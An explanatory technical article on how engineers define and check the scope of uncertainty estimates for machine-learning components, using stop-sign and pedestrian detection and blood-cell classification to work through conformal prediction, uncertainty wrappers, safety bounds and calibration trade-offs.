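# Restricting the scope of uncertainty estimates for machine-learning components

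## What an uncertainty estimate claims, and about which inputs

Engineers restrict the scope of a machine-learning component's uncertainty estimate by stating which inputs it holds for, checking during operation whether the current input is among them, and withholding or raising the estimate when it is not. This matters most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in a car or an aircraft, because the rest of the system acts partly on the estimate. For example, a car's controller might brake if the estimated chance of a missed stop sign is 5% and drive on if it is 0.1%.

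A *data-driven component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data. For example, a learning algorithm can derive a model that recognises stop signs from thousands of labelled photographs, without anyone writing rules for what a stop sign looks like. Kläs (2018) concludes in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty*, a whitepaper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, that developers can only partly specify the behaviour of such a component and cannot assure that it will behave as expected in every case. They can, however, attach an *uncertainty estimate* to its output. This is a stated probability that the output is wrong, or a range or set meant to contain the true answer.

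### Two forms of estimate

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares a method for each form of uncertainty estimate. The uncertainty wrapper, a layer of software around an existing model, estimates how likely a single output is to be wrong. Conformal prediction produces sets or ranges. Both methods come with probabilistic guarantees. The wrapper gave more reliable error probabilities, while a combination of the two methods produced the prediction sets that adapted best to individual inputs.

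An error probability with a guarantee is usually an upper bound, and it comes with a second probability that readers easily overlook. This is the *confidence level*, the probability that a bound computed from a finite sample holds. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel et al., 2022) gives the example of a component that detects stop signs. The dangerous failure is a missed sign with no warning attached, and its probability must stay below 0.2%. If the true rate were exactly 0.2%, a test on 100,000 images with stop signs would produce about 200 misses. A component slightly worse than the target could produce fewer by chance and pass. The engineers therefore accept the bound only if they count fewer than 149 misses, which gives them a confidence level of 99.99%.

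Conformal prediction starts from the other end: the developer fixes the probability and the method finds a range wide enough to meet it. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a simple version for a model that predicts a number:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. On the remaining *n* cases, the calibration set, compute the absolute difference between each prediction and the true value.
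3. Sort the differences and take the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where α is the miss rate the developer will tolerate. Call it *q*.
4. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus *q*.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, *q* is the 90th smallest difference. If a model predicts how long a machine part lasts and *q* is 50 hours, a prediction of 1,000 hours becomes a range from 950 to 1,050. For a classifier, the developer replaces the difference with a score for how badly a candidate answer fits the input, and the set contains every answer that scores at most *q*. A photograph of a large grey canine might yield the set {wolf, dog}.

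The true answer is guaranteed to fall inside the range with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 calibration errors (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which is exactly when the range contains the true value. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the ranges will be wide.

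Both methods depend on held-out data, which the developers did not use to build the model. Kläs warns that estimates derived from the development data may be overconfident, because the model was already fitted to those cases. *Calibration* means both the step of setting the estimates from held-out data and the intended result, agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error frequency. To check that agreement, an evaluator has to count errors across many outputs, because a single correct output neither confirms nor refutes a stated 5% chance of error.

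### An average over a population

Counting over many outputs requires choosing which inputs those outputs come from. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues define the population as images with stop signs from public streets in Germany. The 0.2% is an average over that population, not an estimate for any particular junction or for streets elsewhere.

The conformal guarantee is an average too. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) explains that its probability is taken over inputs, outputs and calibration sets together. A developer would much rather have 90% coverage for each individual input, but the paper reports a proof that no method can guarantee this without strong assumptions about how the output depends on the input. Averaging over calibration sets is also a problem, because a developer has only one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees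 for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) points out that if this set is small, the ranges built from it may contain the true value noticeably less often than intended.

An average uncertainty can hide large differences between kinds of input. In an invented example, a component errs on 1% of inputs of the kind its developers tested and on 40% of all others. Of 1,000 inputs, 900 are of the tested kind and produce 9 errors, while the other 100 produce 40. A developer who pools all the inputs finds 49 errors and reports an uncertainty of 4.9%, which is about five times too high for the tested kind and about eight times too low for the others.

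The pooled figure is still well calibrated. A fresh sample with the same mix would again show about 49 errors in 1,000, so an evaluator who checked only the total would find nothing to correct. But a controller that uses this figure for every input will always brake if its threshold is 2% and never brake if its threshold is 5%, although the two kinds of input call for opposite responses.

The figure also depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the share of unfamiliar inputs rises to 30%, perhaps because the vehicle now works in another region. The true error rate becomes 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%, but the component still reports 4.9% because nothing inside it has changed. The shift also breaks exchangeability, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds. A developer who had recorded 1% for the familiar inputs alone, and had a way to recognise them, would still have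 a correct figure for those inputs.

### Sources of the uncertainty

Separating the causes of error helps explain why the two groups in the example differ. Kläs and Vollmer proposed a classification of these causes in 2018, which Kläs summarises as layers of an onion. The core is *model fit*. Any learned model only approximates the true relation between input and output, so some error remains even on clean inputs of the intended kind. Ordinary testing measures this error. The next layer is *input quality* (originally called data quality), the extra uncertainty from poor resolution, bad light or a camera out of focus. Developers can measure this too if their test data include degraded inputs and a record of how degraded they are.

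The outer layer is *scope compliance*, whether the current input lies inside the set of situations for which developers built and tested the component. If they tested a recogniser on German signs, images from American roads lie outside that set, even when the images are sharp. Test data from the intended setting cannot show how often this will happen, because they contain only cases from inside the set. The information has to come from another source. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) gives the example of comparing a vehicle's GPS coordinates with the borders of the intended region.

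In the invented example, model fit and input quality account for the 1%. The jump to 40% and the growth in the share of unfamiliar inputs both fall under scope compliance.

### Five names for a boundary

Several research communities have defined the inputs for which one may rely on a model, but their definitions differ.

The *target application scope*, or scope for short, is the set of situations in which the component is meant to work and for which its developers tested it. Kläs treats it as a statistical population with limits in time, place and subject, for example all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. The year matters because Germany introduced, changed or retired more than 40 signs in 2017.

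An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a system or component is designed to function, usually written as limits on measurable quantities. The term comes from automotive safety. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, cite the definition from EASA, the European aviation regulator, which mentions environment, geography and time of day. For their own runway detector, they set limits such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle within ±10 degrees. Kläs and colleagues use ODD as another name for the scope. In practice, the two can differ. If a car's ODD includes winter but its developers collected images only from May to October, snow-covered signs are inside the ODD but outside what the tests support. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance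 of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly argues that a model only approximates its ODD and leaves part of it inadequately covered.

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one unlike those in the training data, regardless of what the component was intended to do. The idea is intuitive but hard to define precisely, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show with an image classifier in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Accuracy falls from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they increase the brightness in steps. It is unclear at which step the images become out-of-distribution, and the classifier is still right about most of them after the first.

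Dario and colleagues propose the *model scope*, the set of inputs on which a particular model *f* is correct, or { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }, where Ω(*x*) is the true answer. This boundary is exact and changes with every new model. It also differs from the boundary of the training distribution, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. They call the definition purely theoretical because checking whether an input lies in the model scope requires already knowing the true answer. During operation, engineers have to rely on signs of failure instead.

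*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) replaces correctness with a criterion engineers could check. An input is in scope if the model's internal representation contains the features on which its final stage has been shown to rely. This criterion is meant to catch images that look normal and yield confident outputs even though those features are absent. The resulting set of in-scope inputs differs from the one Guérin and colleagues define, because a model with the right features active may still be wrong.

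Chemists and materials scientists use the term *applicability domain* for the region where they take a model's predictions to be reliable. Morgan and Jacobs (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science*, treat it as a central concern for their field. An applicability domain belongs to a particular model, as the model scope does, but unlike the scope it is a judgement from evidence, and people can make it too wide.

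The most important distinction for uncertainty estimates is between the scope and the model scope, which contains the inputs the model gets right. A French stop sign may resemble German ones so closely that a model with a German scope recognises it. The sign is then inside the model scope, but tests on German streets do not justify an error probability for it because it is outside the scope. Conversely, a component with a 1% error rate inside its scope gets one in a hundred of those inputs wrong. These inputs are outside the model scope, but the estimate still covers them, and its purpose is to state how common they are.

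### What restricting the scope costs

*Coverage* is the share of inputs for which the component gives an answer and an estimate. *Interval coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside the stated ranges or sets. Papers on conformal prediction usually shorten the second term to "coverage", but either quantity can be high while the other is low. A component can answer every input with ranges that are mostly wrong, or answer one input in ten with ranges that nearly always contain the true value. A component can also reach high interval coverage by giving very wide ranges. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues give 0.7 ± 100 as an example of a safe but useless prediction.

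A developer gives up coverage to gain reliability, measured here by the *error rate among accepted inputs*, which is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of outputs the component did not withhold. In the invented example, a perfect check on the scope would lower this rate from 4.9% to 1% and coverage from 100% to 90%. After the shift, the rate would stay at 1% and coverage would fall to 70%. Real checks wrongly reject some familiar inputs and accept some unfamiliar ones. Before the shift, a check that rejects 5% of the familiar inputs and accepts 10% of the unfamiliar ones gives 86.5% coverage and an error rate of about 1.45%. A stricter check that rejects 20% and accepts 2% lowers the error rate to about 1.1%, but it also lowers coverage to about 72%. Selective prediction, in which a model declines the inputs it is most likely to get wrong, involves the same trade-off. The value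 of a stricter check depends on what happens when the component withholds an output, which may be acceptable if a driver can take the wheel but less so if a pilot is a few seconds from the runway.

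## Stop signs: how leaving the scope enters the estimate

*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, a poster by Kläs and Jöckel from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, shows a neural network reporting a "speed limit 50" sign in three situations. In dry weather at coordinates in Mannheim, Germany, the uncertainty wrapper around the network puts the probability of a wrong answer below 0.2%. The bound is 1.7% at the same coordinates in 7 mm of rain an hour, and 100% in dry weather at coordinates in New York.

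The poster also gives a confidence of 99.99%, which is the confidence level the user requests from the wrapper, not the network's own confidence in its answer. The developers intended the network for German roads and have no evidence for a lower bound elsewhere. The New York bound reflects this lack of evidence rather than measured performance on American signs, so it would be correct even if the network read all of them perfectly.

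### The parts of the wrapper

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced the wrapper with traffic-sign recognition as their example. It treats the network as a black box, so developers can put it around any model without changing that model. It can also use data that the network never receives, such as a GPS position or the reading of a rain sensor. Böhm, Broy and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems*, describe its four parts:

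- The *scope model* extracts facts that bear on the scope. From the GPS signal, it works out whether the vehicle is in Germany.
- The *scope compliance model* turns these facts into a probability that the current input lies outside the scope.
- The *quality model* measures conditions that make recognition harder, such as the amount of rain.
- The *quality impact model* turns those conditions into a probability that the output is wrong, provided the input is in scope. It does this with a decision tree.

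The scope compliance model can either check fixed boundaries, such as a national border, or compute how similar the current data are to the development data (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*). The scope in that paper is a roadworthy passenger car driving within Germany. A GPS receiver can check whether the car is in Germany, but checking whether it is roadworthy would need another source of information.

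Whether a condition belongs to quality or to scope depends on the test data. Rain is a quality factor on the poster because developers can count the network's errors on rainy images from the intended setting. Without images of snow-covered signs, they would have to treat heavy snowfall as outside the tested scope.

The wrapper then combines the two probabilities. Call *p* the probability of a wrong output if the current input is in scope, and *o* the probability that it is outside. If one counts every output outside the scope as wrong, the combined estimate is

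*p*(1 − *o*) + *o*.

This reproduces the poster's three cases. In Mannheim, *o* is 0 and the estimate equals *p*, which depends on the rain. In New York, *o* is 1 and the estimate is 100% whatever *p* is. Between these extremes, even a small *o* can account for most of the estimate. If a weak GPS signal near the French border leaves a 10% chance that the car has already crossed, a *p* of 0.2% becomes an estimate of 10.2%.

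Developers sometimes leave out the scope half of the wrapper, which amounts to setting *o* to 0. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) did so for flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that identifies blood cells by the light they scatter and emit under a laser. All their samples came from the intended scope, so a scope model would have had nothing to detect. They suggest that such a model could use the patient's age and gender, or the usual range of the measured intensities. The omission is harmless in their study but might not be in a clinic. All 100 donors were healthy, while doctors would use the cell counts to look for immune disorders. The measurements of a patient with such a disorder could be unlike any in the calibration data, and without a scope model the wrapper could not raise its uncertainty estimate in response.

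### From one image to a whole fleet

The wrapper estimates uncertainty for one input at a time, while the vehicle is driving. Before a manufacturer sells the vehicle, engineers must make a claim about its whole period of use. Kläs and colleagues make such a claim for the stop-sign detector from the previous section, with its target of 0.002 for signs missed without a warning and its confidence level of 0.9999. The engineers derive the 0.002 from a target for the whole function of stopping at intersections. A missed sign does not necessarily cause an accident, because the vehicle may have other sources of information.

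The target happens to equal the poster's 0.2%, but the two figures cover different failures. The poster's figure covers any wrong answer to one image in dry weather, while the target covers only unflagged misses, averaged over all the stop signs the vehicles encounter. Tests for the target need only images that contain stop signs, so they don't measure how often the detector reports a stop sign where there is none, which could make a car brake on an open road.

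From here on, *p* and *o* are probabilities averaged over operation. *p* is the probability of a dangerous failure at a stop sign inside the scope (public streets in Germany), and *o* is the probability that a stop sign the vehicle meets is outside the scope.

1. Every stop sign is either inside or outside the scope. If *f* is the failure probability outside, the overall probability of a dangerous failure is *p*(1 − *o*) + *f·o*.
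2. Engineers can bound *p* by testing and estimate *o* from records of how people use such vehicles. They have no comparable way to determine *f*. There are infinitely many possible inputs outside the scope, and nobody can draw a representative sample of them.
3. They therefore give *f* the highest value a probability can have, which is 1. The result is p(unsafe) ≤ *p*(1 − *o*) + *o*.

The same bound can be written as 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*), since the detector counts as safe only if the sign is in scope and the detector also handles it correctly. (The simplified formula printed in the paper seems to have lost the mark that turns *p* into its complement.)

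Solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate allowed inside the scope, (*T* − *o*)/(1 − *o*), where *T* is the target. If the vehicle never leaves the scope, this is the full 0.002, and the earlier limit of fewer than 149 misses still applies. If one stop sign in 2,000 lies outside the scope, *o* is 0.0005 and the allowed rate falls to about 0.0015, which permits roughly 105 misses by the same kind of calculation. A detector with 130 misses would therefore pass only if its engineers ignored out-of-scope use.

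Testing on more images from German streets would tighten the bound on *p* but leave *o* unchanged. Statistical guarantees in general have the same limitation. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) gives an example with recorded traces of a system's behaviour. A model built from 500 traces will, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶, account for a new trace with probability at least 0.95. Raising 0.95 to 0.98 takes about 1,160 traces. Both guarantees hold only if the recorded traces and the later ones come from the same distribution.

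### Warnings and position checks

Engineers can win back some of the lost margin by checking outputs while the vehicle is driving. One type of check looks for likely failures inside the scope, for example with an uncertainty estimate for each image. Let *d* be the probability that the component flags an output when it has missed a stop sign in scope. Only the unflagged misses count as dangerous, so the bound becomes

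p(unsafe) ≤ *p*(1 − *o*)(1 − *d*) + *o*.

Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector misses about 200 of the 100,000 stop signs and that the check flags 85 of these misses. That is 42.5%, but because 200 cases are few for a confidence level of 99.99%, the lower bound on *d* is only about 0.30. The permitted failure rate still rises from 0.0015 to 0.0021, slightly more than the engineers could allow with no check and no departures from the scope.

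The printed formula subtracts *p·d* where the derivation gives *p·d*(1 − *o*). It therefore counts some failures outside the scope as caught by the check, although *o* counts all of them as dangerous. The difference here is about three in ten million, which is too small to change the rounded results. A somewhat larger issue is that the bounds on *p* and *d* each hold with 99.99% confidence, so they are only guaranteed to hold together with 99.98% confidence.

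The other type of check looks for departures from the scope. Let *g* be the share of out-of-scope cases that it catches:

p(unsafe) ≤ *p*(1 − *o*)(1 − *d*) + *o*(1 − *g*).

In the example, half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the vehicle is outside Germany, and GPS detects 99% of these. The other half have causes that GPS cannot detect, such as a new sign design. This gives *g* = 0.495 and raises the permitted failure rate to 0.0025. Kläs and colleagues include the GPS check in the calculation because data and expert opinion can support its detection rate. They doubt that this is possible for more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

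The table shows the permitted rate at each stage. The last column allows for mistakes in the test data.

| What the argument includes | Permitted failure rate in tests | Misses allowed in 100,000 images | Permitted rate if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only, *o* = 0 | 0.0020 | fewer than 149 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use, *o* = 0.0005 | 0.0015 | about 105 | 0.0005 |
| Also warnings, *d* = 0.30 | 0.0021 | about 160 | 0.0011 |
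| Also the GPS check, *g* = 0.495 | 0.0025 | about 190 | 0.0015 |

Wrong labels can hide failures. If someone has labelled an image of a stop sign as containing none, the detector's miss looks like a correct answer. Kläs and colleagues again assume the worst and treat every labelling fault as a hidden dangerous failure, so they add the whole fault rate to the measured failure rate. In the first row, this lowers the limit from 149 misses to 64. One wrong label in 1,000 lowers the limit more than one stop sign in 2,000 outside the scope, so engineers who worry only about borders could overlook the larger problem.

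None of these formulas contains a term for false alarms. A component that flagged every output would have *d* = 1 and *g* = 1 and meet any target, but its coverage would be zero. Each warning also needs a response, such as slowing down, switching to a simpler algorithm proven safe, or asking the driver to take over. Engineers therefore have to set a separate limit on how often the component may withhold its answer.

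### When no test result is good enough

If the detector never failed inside its scope, *p* would be 0 and the bound would still equal *o*, so the bound can't be lower than the probability of leaving the scope. Once *o* reaches 0.002 in the example, the permitted failure rate inside the scope is zero, and no test result can support the claim.

The practical limit on *o* is slightly lower, because a finite test cannot establish that *p* is exactly 0. With no misses in 100,000 images, the upper bound on *p* at 99.99% confidence is about 0.00009, so the engineers could tolerate an *o* of at most about 0.0019.

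A scope check lowers this floor because it replaces *o* with *o*(1 − *g*). Better failure detection inside the scope would not lower it, since *d* applies only to the first term. With the GPS check from the example, the floor would reach 0.002 only when *o* was about 0.004, assuming foreign travel still accounted for half of the departures. If *o* grew because Germany redesigned its stop signs, *g* would fall and the check would help little.

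### Is certain failure too pessimistic?

A detector for German stop signs will probably recognise many French ones, so suppose that it misses only 5% of the stop signs outside its scope. With *o* = 0.0005, these misses add only 0.000025 to the overall failure probability, about 1% of the engineers' target, and the detector could still meet that target with a failure rate of nearly 0.002 in the tests. The engineers set aside a quarter of the target for this risk because they assume that the detector always fails outside its scope.

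The 5% is hard to justify. Tests on French streets could justify it for France, but developers who have a representative sample of French signs can extend the scope to include them. Only what they have not sampled then remains outside, and a low failure rate for that part would be a guess. Developers could ask experts for a cautious upper limit on *f*, say 0.5, since the method already relies on experts for *o*. But experts can use past records to judge how often cars cross a border, and they have much less evidence about how a neural network will respond to a sign that no one has designed yet.

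In a safety argument for a fleet, the pessimistic assumption about *f* also does fairly little harm. It overstates the failure probability by *o*(1 − *f*), which can never exceed *o*, so the overstatement is small if engineers have kept *o* small for other reasons.

The drawback is much greater in the wrapper, where *o* describes the current input. When the car enters France, *o* jumps to 1 and the estimate goes to 100%, even if the true error rate has hardly changed. A controller that acts on this estimate will ignore the detector for as long as the car stays there. Groß and colleagues, writing about combining estimates from successive images, warn that overly cautious estimates can make a system unusable or restrict its performance. Ignoring the detector in France may be acceptable for a car that crosses the border once a year, but daily crossings are a good reason to test the detector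 in both countries.

### Narrow and wide scopes

Developers choose the scope, and their choice moves risk between the two terms of the bound. A narrow scope contains fewer kinds of situation, so it is easier to collect a representative test set and to achieve a low *p*, but vehicles leave it more often. In an invented example, developers restrict a detector to daylight, but 30% of its stop signs are encountered after dark. Even if a light sensor caught 99% of these cases, the remaining 1% would add 0.003 to the bound, more than the entire target of 0.002.

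The same formula shows whether including a particular group of inputs in the scope lowers the bound. Suppose French stop signs make up a share *s* of all the stop signs the fleet meets. If France is outside the scope, the group adds *s*(1 − *g*) to the bound, where *g* is now the rate at which the scope check detects this group. If France is inside, the group adds *s* times the rate of unflagged misses on French signs. Including France therefore lowers the bound if the detector's unflagged misses there are rarer than the scope check's failures. GPS fails to detect 1% of the cases, so on safety grounds France belongs in the scope only if the rate of unflagged misses on French stop signs is below 1%.

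For conditions that no runtime check can recognise, *g* is 0, and including them in the scope helps at any failure rate below 100%. Faded signs may be an example, because the vehicle has no independent way to detect fading. Developers therefore do better to put faded signs in the test set and accept a higher *p* than to declare them out of scope. A narrow scope is useful mainly where a reliable measurement can show that the vehicle has left it.

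A manufacturer might reasonably accept a slightly higher bound to include France in the scope, as long as the bound stays below the target. The vehicle then gets an answer at French intersections, where a GPS check would give it only a warning.

If developers extend a scope to conditions they have hardly tested, *p* may barely change, even though the evidence for those conditions is poor. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes estimating performance separately for each operating situation, compares clear days with foggy dawns. On its scale, the uncertainty due to limited evidence is 0.0005 for clear days but 0.083 for foggy dawns, which have only 22 observations. Pooling all the observations gives one narrow range that hides this difference. In the paper's simulations, the guarantees for snowy nights and foggy dawns become steadily too favourable as more clear-day results are assigned to the wrong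 condition.

### Estimating how often vehicles leave the scope

Kläs and colleagues base their estimate of *o* on an expert forecast, which draws on the past locations of vehicles in the fleet, the images those vehicles recorded, and the rate at which the authorities have changed traffic signs. They concede that statistics alone can rarely supply *o* and ask that expert estimates be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. This is a weaker basis than the one for *p*, where a binomial calculation shows what 99.99% confidence means for a test on 100,000 images, because no similar calculation shows how pessimistic an expert has to be.

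An *o* of 0.0005 is hard to achieve. For a car driven 300 hours a year, it means only nine minutes outside the scope. A fleet would reach that share if one car in 40 spent six hours a year on foreign roads, even without counting new sign designs or other changes. For a car sold in the middle of Europe, the real share could easily be higher.

The bound concerns stop signs, so *o* has to be the share of stop signs that lie outside the scope, not the share of driving time. If stop signs are more common along the foreign part of a journey than at home, the share of driving time abroad will understate *o*. Engineers would have to count encounters with stop signs, which requires the recorded images as well as the positions.

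Sample size matters here, as it does in testing. To support an *o* of at most 0.0005 at 99.99% confidence, engineers would need about 18,400 independently sampled encounters with none outside the scope, and more if they found any. *CUBICS* treats the limited data on how often each situation occurs as a separate source of uncertainty, and notes that a pooled estimate leaves it out. Even a very large sample would describe only the past, so it would not include a sign design that the authorities introduce next year.

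For this reason, Kläs and colleagues treat *o* as a function of time that can only increase. Some signs get a new design, and street scenes change as new types of building and road user appear. Their value of 0.0005 holds for one date. Suppose, for illustration, that *o* reaches 0.0005 after one year and grows by the same amount each year. Without runtime checks, the permitted failure rate would be about 0.0015 after one year, 0.0010 after two and 0.0005 after three. After four years it would be zero, although the detector would still perform as well on the original signs as it did on the day of the test. The engineers thus have to decide in advance how long their claim should hold and use the value of *o* for the end of that period. To extend the period, they would have to collect new images, test again and update the scope.

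The estimate of *o* is also an average over vehicles, so the fleet as a whole could meet the target even if some cars do not. A commuter who lives in Kehl, Germany, and works in Strasbourg might meet half of her stop signs in France. Even if a GPS check catches 99% of these, the French signs it misses would make up 0.5% of all the stop signs she meets. Under the worst-case assumption, these signs alone give her car a failure probability of 0.005, two and a half times the target.

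## Pedestrians: dividing the scope into regions

The error rate can also vary widely inside the scope. A detector may find nearly every pedestrian 5 metres away on a clear day and miss most of them at 20 metres in fog. Developers can therefore divide the scope into regions and estimate the error rate in each one. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs did this for pedestrian detection in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*.

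Their detector was YOLOv3, a neural network that draws a rectangle around each object it recognises. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the drawn and true rectangles was at least 25% of the area the two covered together. The scope was a vehicle in urban Germany at various times and in many kinds of weather, with pedestrians up to 25 metres away. The images came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, which also recorded the weather, the distance to each pedestrian and how much of the pedestrian was hidden.

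A real car would need another sensor for some of these facts, since a camera system that misses a pedestrian cannot measure the pedestrian's distance. The resulting error rates also come from CARLA's images, so applying them to German streets would require evidence that the detector performs equally well there.

### How a decision tree draws the regions

A decision tree, the part of the wrapper that deals with input quality, divides the scope into regions. The learning algorithm starts with all the training images and looks for the factor and threshold that best separate correct detections from wrong ones. It then repeats the search within each resulting group. In an example from the slides for the study, the detector is wrong in 28% of all cases. The first split produces one group with an error rate of 13% and another with 46%, and the error rates of the final regions range from 5% to 93%.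 An engineer can follow the path to any region to see the conditions that define it.

The 1.2 million training images had weather settings spread evenly over their possible range, so rare conditions such as thick fog were common enough for the algorithm to learn from. Gerber and colleagues used about 400,000 images each for calibration and evaluation, with weather drawn from ten years of real observations. They counted each region's errors on the calibration images, which the algorithm had not used to draw the regions, and calculated an upper bound at 99.99% confidence.

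### What the division gains

Gerber and colleagues measured the quality of the estimates with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output). Lower scores are better. For example, an estimate of 10% gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the output is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The score has three components:

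Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability.

- *Variance* depends only on the detector. If its overall error rate is *r*, the variance is *r*(1 − *r*), which is also the score for stating *r* every time.
- *Resolution* measures how far the error rates in groups of outputs with the same estimate differ from *r*. Variance minus resolution is the *unspecificity*, the part of the variance that the estimates fail to explain.
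- *Unreliability* measures how far the stated probabilities differ from the observed error rates in those groups. The part due to estimates that are too low is the *overconfidence*.

The variance in the study was 0.203, and the decision tree scored 0.122, so dividing the scope lowered the score by 40%. Unreliability was only 0.0007, or a typical gap of 2.6 percentage points between stated and observed error rates. Almost none of the unreliability was overconfidence, as expected from upper bounds with such a high confidence level.

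### What each extra region costs

Every division leaves fewer calibration cases per region. The effect is easiest to calculate for a region without any failures. If the true error rate is *e*, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *e* at which this probability has fallen to 1 − CL, where CL is the confidence level:

upper bound = 1 − (1 − CL)^(1/*n*).

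| Calibration cases, none of them failures | Upper bound at 99.99% confidence | Upper bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.92% | 0.46% |
| 200 | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 17% | 8.8% |

Ten regions of 1,000 cases therefore each get a bound ten times as high as the one for all 10,000 cases, even if the component makes no errors in any of them. The confidence that all ten bounds hold at once also falls, to 99.9%.

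Dividing the scope into regions can decide whether a component passes. Suppose the stop-sign detector from the previous section misses 140 of 100,000 signs, which is few enough to meet its target of 0.2%. If its engineers divide the images into ten equal regions and find 14 misses in each, the bound for every region is about 0.34%, and all ten fail. Even with no misses, a region would need about 4,600 images to support a bound of 0.2%.

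Dividing the scope leaves fewer cases in each region, but this raises the upper bound on the error rate proportionally much less for a component that often fails than for one that rarely does. With an error rate of 28%, as in the pedestrian study, the upper bound is about 30% for 10,000 cases and about 34% for 1,000.

Conformal prediction has the same difficulty if developers calculate a separate range width for each region. In an example from Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues with 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, about 46% of predictors cover less than 90% of cases, and about 10% cover less than 86%. Their method therefore adds a confidence level, which the uncertainty wrapper already has. To reach 90% coverage with 95% confidence, it would set the width by the 96th smallest of the 100 errors instead of the 91st. This makes the ranges wider, and a region with fewer than 29 calibration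 cases cannot support the claim.

Another response is to draw as few regions as possible. *CP4SBI* (2025), which concerns statistical inference from simulations, uses a regression tree to approximate the coarsest division in which the error distribution is the same throughout each region. Splitting a region further would leave fewer calibration cases in each part without making the estimates more accurate. *LoBoost* (2026), which is for models made of many decision trees, also calculates a separate threshold for each region. It requires developers to fix the regions without looking at the true answers in the calibration set.

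### Blood cells and rare errors

Jöckel and colleagues applied the wrapper to much more accurate models in their blood-cell study. Each model predicted whether a measured cell belonged to a particular type. The reported variances imply error rates of about 0.5% for lymphocytes, a group of white blood cells, and about 0.2% for B cells, one of their subtypes. The regions were based on factors such as the brightness of the markers on a cell and the density of similar cells in the same blood sample.

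The lymphocyte model probably made about 10,000 errors in its 2.3 million calibration measurements, but errors become scarce once a tree divides the data into regions. Jöckel and colleagues removed regions with fewer than 200 calibration cases for lymphocytes and fewer than 50 for the subtypes. A B-cell region of 50 cases would contain 0.1 errors on average. Even if it contained none, the upper bound on its error rate would be 8.8% at the 99% confidence level they used, nearly 50 times the model's overall error rate. A pedestrian region of the same size would contain about 14 errors.

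A low error rate also makes a low Brier score easier to achieve. The best wrapper for natural killer cells, another lymphocyte subtype, scored 0.0043, compared with 0.122 for pedestrians. Stating the overall error rate every time would have scored 0.0066, so the wrapper improved on that by 35%, slightly less than in the pedestrian study. Unreliability made up 13% of the wrapper's score, compared with 0.5% for the pedestrian tree.

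Jöckel and colleagues also added up the estimates for single cells to get a range for the share of each cell type in a blood sample. Most of the ranges contained the true share, but some were too narrow. They suspect that the calibration cases were not independent, because the 2.3 million measurements came from only 33 blood samples. In the extreme case, where all the cells in a sample behave alike, there are effectively only 33 cases, and an error-free region would have an upper bound of 13%. Too few errors would not explain the narrow ranges, because a small sample makes an upper bound higher.

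The same concern applies to the pedestrian images, because successive images of one person crossing a road are very similar. Gerber and colleagues kept each recorded sequence within a single dataset, which makes the evaluation fairer, but the images within a sequence are still not independent. The effective number of calibration cases was therefore probably well below 400,000.

### Jumps at the edges

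If the tree has a threshold at 15 metres, its estimate of the risk of a missed detection can change abruptly when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, although the actual risk should barely change. In the example from the slides, the estimate rises from 16% to 43% when the distance increases from 11.450 to 11.451 metres and everything else stays the same. A controller with a risk threshold between 16% and 43% could switch back and forth because of noise in the distance measurement.

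Gerber and colleagues point out that such jumps do not invalidate the estimates statistically, since each estimate is an average over a region. But that average may be too low for particular inputs. In an invented example, the error rate rises steadily from 5% at 5 metres to 45% at 25 metres, and a tree splits the range at 15 metres. If pedestrians are equally common at all distances, the averages are 15% and 35%. The true error rate at 15 metres is 25%, so the estimate is about ten points too low just before the split and ten points too high just after it. Four equal regions would halve these gaps, but each region would have half as many calibration cases.

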